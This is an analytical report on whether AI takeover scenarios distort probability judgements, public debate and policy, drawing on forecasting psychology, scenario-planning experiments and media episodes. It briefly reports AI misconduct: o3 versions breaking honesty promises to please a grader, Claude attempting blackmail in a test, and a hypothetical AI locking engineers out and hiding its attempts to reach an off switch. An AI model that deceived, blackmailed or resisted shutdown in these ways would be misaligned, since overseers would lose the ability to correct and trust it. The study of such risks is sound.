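Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it added that he did so to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent ranked it higher. The effect was strongest for motives that were believable but not obvious. A good takeover story supplies this kind of motive when it explains why an AI system would hide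 its aims.

Part of the effect may come from the wording. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), Ralph Hertwig and others have objected that participants understand words such as "probable" and "and" differently from the experimenters. A forecaster might have read "an invasion and a suspension" as "a suspension, if there is an invasion", which would make a higher figure reasonable.

A test with an imaginary die avoids both words. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and 59 people chose which sequence of rolls to bet on. One was red, green, red, red, red, and the other added a green at the end. The longer sequence can't turn up without the shorter one, but 63 per cent preferred it, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die's. When Tversky and Kahneman showed other students a written argument for each side of a similar bet, 76 per cent picked the correct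 argument. People can follow the rule when somebody points it out, though a similar argument helped much less with a question about a woman's personality.

### Imagining the result

A story can make an event seem more likely even if it tells people nothing new. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment run before the 1976 American presidential election, in which 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than the other students did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

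In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record didn't change. Imagining an outcome can therefore affect one judgement without affecting a closely related one.

The *simulation heuristic* is the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easier to imagine. The AI Futures Project mentions it when warning that writing a scenario can make its author overconfident. Authors may be more prone to it than readers, because they spend months picturing one future and far less time picturing others.

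### Chances that add up to more than one

Scenario consultants claim the opposite effect. Econlib (2006) describes an industry that offers to reduce overconfidence by having businesspeople imagine reasons they might be wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea in research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), an almost 20-year study of experts' political and economic forecasts.

Some of Tetlock's experts estimated the chance that Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. They then considered more detailed futures, which combined election results, the referendum, the state of the economy and how bitter the dispute became. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the simple question but to an average of 1.58 for the detailed futures. The second total should also have been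 1, so the experts' estimates were inconsistent regardless of what happened to Canada.

Tetlock had divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better, but they did worse in this exercise, with an average total of 2.09. This seems to be because they were open to new stories and so gave some weight to nearly every one.

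Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a forecaster first gives Canada a 20 per cent chance of breaking up and an 80 per cent chance of staying together. The forecaster then considers four ways each could happen, and gives 15 per cent to each kind of break-up and 25 per cent to each way of staying together. The total is now 160 per cent. Dividing everything by 1.6 brings it back to 100, but the chance of a break-up is now 37.5 per cent, nearly twice the original figure. Tetlock's foxes also ended up with different estimates from the ones they started with, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

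*Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, adds that the exercise raised experts' probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. This is weaker evidence of error than the totals, because an event may have been likelier than people thought even though it didn't happen.

Splitting a future into parts can therefore make an estimate too low or too high. Carlsmith's calculation splits one story into steps that must all happen, which may make the result too low. The total in Tetlock's exercise was too high because the exercise split each outcome into alternative stories. Anyone who adds up separate estimates for an AI takeover, a coup, a war and gradual disempowerment also risks getting a total that is too high.

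### Experiments on scenario planning

Tetlock's experts had to attach a probability to every branch, which most scenario planners avoid. Studies of more typical scenario exercises have had mixed results. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all with students:

- Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, so they had become less confident. The study had no control group.
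- Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology students for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group.
- Meissner and Wulf (2013) found a benefit. Scenarios reduced framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts come in different words, and participants thought their decisions were better.

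People's feeling that they made a better decision is poor evidence that they did, but the reduction in framing bias is a more objective result. The two findings on confidence are harder to judge, because losing confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident, and nobody can check Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts until the 2040s.

Phadnis and colleagues worked with transport executives, officials and other experts in three one-day workshops. The experts considered real decisions about investments in American roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first studied one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and later heard how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

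At the port workshop, 69 per cent of judgements changed after the experts had considered all the scenarios, but average confidence barely changed, rising from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Considering a single scenario tended to shift opinions in favour of investments that suited it. Of the changed judgements about investments that a group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. The experts were supposed to be judging the investments for the real future, and nobody had told them that their scenario was the most likely. However, the same experts had voted on which investments were useful, so some may have been staying consistent with their votes.

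After one scenario, experts changed only 37 per cent of the judgements they had made with complete certainty, compared with 71 per cent of all their judgements. A vivid scenario may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider their views.

Scenarios may have helped in the third workshop by moving experts towards more flexible strategies, which are useful when nobody knows which future is coming. Before the workshop, 65 per cent of recommendations favoured the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects. After the experts had considered several scenarios, this fell to 50 per cent, and support for one of the more flexible strategies nearly doubled to 23 per cent. But Phadnis and colleagues had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

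Schoemaker suggested that scenario planning could work *because* of the conjunction fallacy. If people's ranges are too narrow, a persuasive story about an extreme outcome could partly correct this bias by making the outcome seem likelier than it should, which would widen the range. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, note that neither the transport workshops nor their own experiment reproduced the effect. Schoemaker objected that later studies had used different procedures. In a reply, Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) accepted that no single study could settle the question, but thought the evidence was increasingly against his explanation.

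Derbyshire and colleagues also tested complexity in a later experiment on house prices and COVID-19. Some participants saw diagrams with many causes and links, while others saw simpler ones, and there was no significant difference in how widely the groups' estimates ranged. So extra detail doesn't always make people consider more extreme futures, though a diagram is much less vivid than a story.

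### Plots from films

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network starts a nuclear war and sends a human-looking robot to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. People who worry about AI often hear that they have mistaken such films for evidence. Even Yudkowsky warns against this mistake, which he calls generalising from fictional evidence. Screenwriters usually need a visible enemy and heroes with some chance of winning to make a good film, but that gives us no reason to expect a real AI system to behave like the one on screen.

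A familiar plot can also make other dangers harder to imagine. Someone who expects hostile robots may not worry about a helpful system that has behaved well for years, or about gradual disempowerment, which has no villain. Tetlock noticed a similar problem with vivid stories about Quebec. According to Bet On It, he wrote that "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

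A memorable part can seem larger than the whole that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman gave students 60 seconds to list seven-letter words. The students listed an average of 6.4 words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word in the first group also belongs in the second. Other students expected a few pages of a novel to contain nearly three times as many "ing" words as words with "n" in sixth place. The "ing" ending made it easier to search their memories. The experiment did not involve films, but by analogy, films may make robot wars come to mind so quickly that people mistake them for most of what could go wrong with AI.

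The charge is fair against someone who expects AI to hate its makers and can cite only film plots as support, but not against an argument that rests on other evidence, such as the experiment in which versions of o3 broke promises to please a grader. People can also reason badly from fiction by dismissing a danger because it sounds like a film. Screenwriters have imagined pandemics and nuclear wars too, and that isn't evidence of how likely either is.

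### One story for many similar futures

Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that each one stands for a family of similar futures, and that nobody expects every detail to come true. If only three of the ten details at the start of this section affect the ending, the relevant chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, instead of 11 per cent for all ten.

This is a good answer when the writer can say which details matter. In the story of Sable, it makes little difference whether the AI was working on mathematics when it first outwitted its developers, but it matters greatly that no rival system was close behind. Readers often can't tell which details matter. The AI Futures Project admits that a scenario doesn't distinguish the parts its writers are sure of from the parts they are not, or show which details the outcome depends on. Interrupting a story to give the probability of each event would be awkward,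 so AI 2027 used footnotes and supplements for this purpose.

Even with the essential steps marked, someone still has to estimate how likely the whole family of scenarios is. A reader who has just spent an hour reading one of them could easily judge the whole family by how believable that one seemed. In that case, the reply corrects the arithmetic without removing the bias. The reply also fails when a small change leads to a different ending, as a change in the committee's vote does in AI 2027.

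### Many routes to disaster

Each route to catastrophe may be unlikely, but there could be many of them. If there are *n* independent routes and each has probability *p*,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 independent routes at 2 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 33 per cent. Someone who read the 20 stories one at a time and found each far-fetched could badly underestimate the danger. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about scenarios in general. People who judge by stories rate outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

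The formula works only if the routes are independent. Suppose all 20 require a misaligned superintelligence, which has a 10 per cent chance of existing, and each then has a 20 per cent chance of leading to disaster. Every route still has an overall chance of 2 per cent, but the total is only 9.9 per cent, and adding more stories could never take it above 10. The disagreement is then about how likely the shared premise is, which the number of stories does not help to settle.

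The probability given to each route also has to be sound, and Tetlock's results suggest that listing many routes inflates these probabilities. If each of the 20 independent routes really had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 18 per cent instead of 33.

If people tend to overlook the ways a careful plan can fail, they may underestimate the danger from AI, because keeping it under control is such a plan. But they may also overestimate the danger, because an AI system's plan to seize power could fail in many ways too. The first argument is strongest when any one failure would be disastrous and impossible to repair. The second is strongest when the system has to get past several defences that don't share the same weakness.

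### Dangers nobody has described

The story may have improved the Istanbul forecasts by supplying a missing cause. Perhaps 0.47 per cent was a reasonable estimate for an invasion followed by a break in relations, and the first group's 0.14 per cent was much too low because few of its members had thought of Poland. The conjunction rule shows that the two averages conflict, but not which of them is wrong.

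A third group could help to separate these explanations. Its members would read about a possible invasion of Poland and then estimate the chance of a break in relations for any reason. If their estimate was well above 0.14 per cent, the story would have either made them think of a cause the first group had missed or merely made a break easier to imagine. A fourth group could read about a cause that everyone already had in mind. If its estimate rose just as much, ease of imagining would seem the better explanation.

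People neglect possibilities that nobody has described, which is a strong reason to write scenarios but a weaker reason to trust the probabilities people give after reading them. A story draws attention to one neglected danger and leaves the others neglected. If writers describe only disasters, readers will also neglect the ways a disaster might not happen, such as an early accident that leads companies to change how they train AI. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can help to stimulate the imagination and to show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to assess probabilities.

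The transport workshops and Tetlock's exercise fit that advice. In the workshops, experts who compared several scenarios to decide what to build did not become more confident on average, and they moved towards flexible plans. Tetlock's exercise required experts to estimate the probability of every branch, and they gave inconsistent answers. A planner could therefore estimate the chance of an AI takeover before reading any scenarios, use the scenarios to look for causes and safeguards the estimate had missed, and then revise that single estimate. It might still be too high, but the planner could identify the new information that had changed it.

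## Do threat scenarios mislead the public or change the future?

A scenario that leads one reader to overrate a danger does little harm, but one that reaches millions of people, or a vice president, could affect public concern, spending and law. It could also change the future it describes, an effect known as *reflexivity*. Critics in technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society, worry mainly that remote dangers have too much influence on present decisions.

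### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann first made this complaint about nanotechnology. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to arguments that begin with something that might be possible one day and end with a demand on people now. For example, if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is true, but some enthusiasts concluded that anyone who doubts today's research is already complicit in murder. A complete argument would have three parts:

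- if A happens, B will be a serious problem;
- A is likely enough, and close enough, to matter now;
- so people should start working on B.

Nordmann complains that the second part is left out. One workshop noted that paralysed patients could send a computer 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002. Its draft minutes added that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate as fast as natural speech by 2020. The minutes neither claimed that the trend would continue nor questioned it, so readers could easily mistake the date for a finding.

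Nordmann considers ethical concern a scarce resource that people waste on implausible futures. He sees the response to global warming as a better approach. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, without stopping to work out the ethics of life in a flooded world.

Nordmann was right that a bare possibility is a poor reason for action, but human-level AI has turned out to be a poor example of an incredible future. Bostrom had argued that it was important to consider such AI because nobody could rule it out within 50 years. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists can't offer absolute proof. But the median date for human-level AI in the 2023 survey of researchers was 2047, which is within Bostrom's 50 years.

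Nordmann also insists that present conditions determine whether the "if" can come true. Testing this for an AI takeover means finding out how training affects the aims of current systems, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and how much AI speeds up AI research, as METR did at Anthropic. A scenario based on such evidence supplies at least part of the missing step. Nordmann doesn't settle how likely a danger must be to justify preparing for it. When preparation takes many years, waiting until the danger is obvious may leave too little time.

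### What 81 papers take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar gaps in academic work on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They kept papers in English that focused mainly on existential risk, particularly AI's part in it.

| Stage | Papers left |
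|---|---|
| Search results | 233 |
| After removing duplicates | 188 |
| After reading the abstracts | 110 |
| After reading the full papers | 81 |

At least two of the three researchers read each paper in the final sample. They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks. A considerable share link the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar qualities, and tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will acquire them. Dates and probabilities are also very common, and Bareis and colleagues argue that these figures make writers seem precise and turn them into "experts" on the future.

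Bareis and colleagues found little discussion in the papers of the conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. In almost all of them, AI's abilities simply keep growing. In one exception, Thorstad argues that hardware limits and falling research productivity could prevent runaway growth. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

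The finding about consciousness weakens the papers that rely on consciousness, but not the usual takeover argument, which requires only a system that pursues aims and plans well, whether or not it feels anything. The missing social context is a more serious fault, because shortages of chips or electricity could slow an intelligence explosion and governments could intervene. But a paper's failure to consider these obstacles doesn't show that they would be enough to stop one. The review also describes its results with phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution", so readers can't tell how common each fault is.

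Bareis and colleagues chose the two databases because they expected journals to hold arguments to a high standard. That makes the weaknesses more embarrassing for academic publishing, but the choice leaves out most of the best-known scenarios. They note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and that critics of existential risk also seem to publish elsewhere. Their search also predated AI 2027, whose plot depends on computing power, company revenue and rivalry with China, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is almost entirely about the economy, culture and the state. The review is therefore good evidence about one part of the academic literature but weak evidence about scenarios in general.

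### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Critics like these fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that the easiest risk to discuss isn't necessarily the greatest.

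*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style the same across topics.

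Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the differences from the control group:

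| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, about three of 69 tests would still look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction argument. The fall of 0.42, the study's best evidence for distraction, narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

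Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the results as an example of a wider pattern in which one worry about AI tends to add to another.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, since participants read the headlines once and answered in the same survey. Ratings also don't require people to prioritize. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring highly, whereas an editor has to choose which to put on the front page.

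### Public concern and public money

Parliaments also have limited time, and ministries have limited staff. Suppose a ministry has 40 people working on fraud and discrimination by AI. If it hires 20 more to test advanced models because it fears extinction, the original work continues. If it instead moves 20 of the 40 to the new task, it halves the staff working on present harms. The minister might give the same speech about extinction in both cases, and voters might be equally worried.

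Bareis and colleagues have evidence that threat scenarios have entered political speeches. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center also helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of existential risk, became chair of a European working group on rules for general-purpose AI.

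These examples show that the warnings reached people with power. To show that the warnings displaced other work, a researcher would have to compare budgets, staff and laws before and after, and estimate what governments would otherwise have done. Bareis and colleagues don't attempt this. Some policies also serve both purposes, because an agency that can inspect a model for dangerous abilities may be able to inspect it for bias.

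Critics also suspect AI companies of promoting stories about uncontrollable AI to raise their value. That motive is a good reason to check a company's claims, but a company can profit from a true warning.

### Warnings that feed a race

A warning can prevent what it describes only if somebody knows how to act on it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that posts about doomsday leave the public anxious and unsure how to respond. AI 2040, published two months earlier, does recommend a plan.

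Officials may also draw a different lesson than the writer intended. On 25 June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House of Representatives committee, played a clip from the film *The Matrix* at the committee's hearing on AI and competition with China. In the clip, the last humans fight an army of machines. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and told members that "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress" (U.S. Congress, 2025).

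The machines in the film obey nobody, so an American company that built them would be in as much danger as a Chinese one. Krishnamoorthi moved from AI that escapes control, which is a reason to slow down, to AI under the wrong government's control, which can be a reason to hurry. Other members kept to the first danger. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, recounts how Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.

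AI 2027 met a similar response. In May 2025, the journalist Ross Douthat interviewed JD Vance, the American vice president, about topics that included AI's possible effects on society (Metacast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Vance said he had read the scenario. When asked about a pause if AI began to escape human control, he worried that China might not pause too. Some readers of AI 2027 thought this meant the story had failed, because Vance still saw AI as an arms race. Others were pleased that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. The interview doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy.

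A scenario can start a race even if nobody wants one. Suppose two governments would each start a crash AI programme only if they thought the other was more likely than not to start one. Both put the chance at 30 per cent, so neither does. Then a widely read story about an AI race raises one government's estimate to 60 per cent. It starts a programme as a precaution, which gives the other a good reason to follow. The story has helped to cause the race, even if it ended in disaster as a warning against racing. A believable account of how the two governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement not to race might have the opposite effect.

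### A story and the stock market

On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced many office workers, and companies have spent the savings on more AI, which has led to more layoffs. Unemployed professionals can't repay their mortgages, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and American shares have fallen by 38 per cent. The post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026).

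The next day the S&P 500 fell by 1 per cent and the Dow Jones by 1.7 per cent. Shares in Uber, American Express, Mastercard and DoorDash, all named in the essay, fell by between 4 and 6 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The market's fall that day had other causes. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) lists President Trump's new tariffs first, along with continuing worries about companies that could lose out to AI. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, adds that Anthropic had just advertised new programming abilities, which hurt the shares of IBM and Microsoft. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compares Citrini's essay to Orson Welles's radio play about a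 Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news, but warns that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. The falls in the shares of companies Citrini named are better evidence of the essay's influence than the fall in the whole market, but the other news may also have contributed to them.

Investors didn't need to mistake the story for news. Suppose an investor had given Citrini's crisis no chance at all and now gives it a 2.6 per cent chance. Ignoring everything else, the expected fall in the index is

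0.026 × 38 per cent ≈ 1 per cent

So even if the essay had caused the whole fall, investors might only have been taking a neglected possibility slightly more seriously. Citrini and Shah had said they hoped to better prepare readers for unlikely but severe outcomes.

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel noted that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. It argued that if companies tried to replace workers very quickly, their demand for computing power would raise its price until some people were cheaper than AI. It also expected the owners of AI to spend or invest their profits, and thought the crisis could happen only if they did neither. The rebuttal is stronger against a sudden collapse than against a long squeeze on wages.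 Lichtenberg notes that British wages stagnated during part of the industrial revolution even as output per person grew.

The fall in share prices didn't make the scenario come true, because the crash it describes is caused by mass unemployment, not by investors reading about a crash. The essay could still affect employment if managers who feared that rivals would cut staff first cut their own sooner. Axios doubts the essay's assumption that Washington would not respond aggressively to rising unemployment, and reading the essay might lead the government to respond sooner.

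### Stories that AI systems learn from

Unlike earlier scenarios, AI threat scenarios can also become training data for the kind of system they describe. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include novels, essays and forum posts about machines that deceive their makers. A model that has learned how AI characters usually behave might behave the same way when somebody addresses it as an AI. If so, writing about misalignment could make misalignment slightly more likely.

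In the o3 experiment, invented documents about the grader largely determined whether the late version kept its promise of honesty, so documents can have a large effect of this kind. But those documents described the model's own situation, and the researchers deliberately trained it on them. Takeover stories are fiction or speculation, and they make up a tiny part of a model's training data.

The spread of Sydney, the hostile chatbot personality, is closer to the worry that models will learn hostile behavior from stories about AI. It shows that models can learn such a character from internet text, but not that they adopt it unprompted, which is what would matter for a takeover.

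The most direct test would compare models that differ only in whether their training text included stories of hostile AI. Researchers would also have to test the models after the later training that companies use to make them helpful and safe, since this might remove the effect or merely hide it. If the stories did matter, a developer could filter them out or add many examples of AI behaving well. But a model that knew nothing about deceptive AI might be less useful to people trying to detect it. Writers could still publish their scenarios for human readers, provided developers could identify them and leave them out of the training text.

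### Scoring a disaster that didn't happen

Suppose a company reads the invented scenario from the beginning of this report, in which AI systems lock engineers out, and moves the off switch out of AI systems' reach. Five years later, nobody has been locked out. The writer can say the warning worked, and a sceptic can say there was never any danger.

Suppose the writer had put the chance of a lockout at 20 per cent if the company did nothing and 5 per cent if it moved the switch, while the sceptic had said 1 per cent either way. Five quiet years favour the sceptic in both cases, but not by much:

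| | Chance of no lockout: writer | Chance of no lockout: sceptic | Odds in the sceptic's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company does nothing | 80% | 99% | 1.24 to 1 |
| Company moves the switch | 95% | 99% | 1.04 to 1 |

Once the company has acted, observers can learn almost nothing from the outcome about who was right, and the more effective the precaution, the less they can learn.

Company records may help show whether the writer or the sceptic was right. If the company recorded its systems repeatedly trying to reach the switch, the writer was right about an important step, even though the scenario's ending never happened. If another company with similar systems left its switch where it was and recorded no such attempts, the sceptic is more likely to be right. But a system good at hiding might leave no record, and for an existential catastrophe there is no second, unprotected world to compare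 with ours.

The opposite problem arises when a scenario helps cause what it describes. If two governments began an AI race after reading about one, the writer would seem to have predicted it well, even though it might not have happened without the story. In both cases, it helps to state in advance what would happen if people ignored the warning and what would happen if they acted on it, although events can test only one of the two forecasts.
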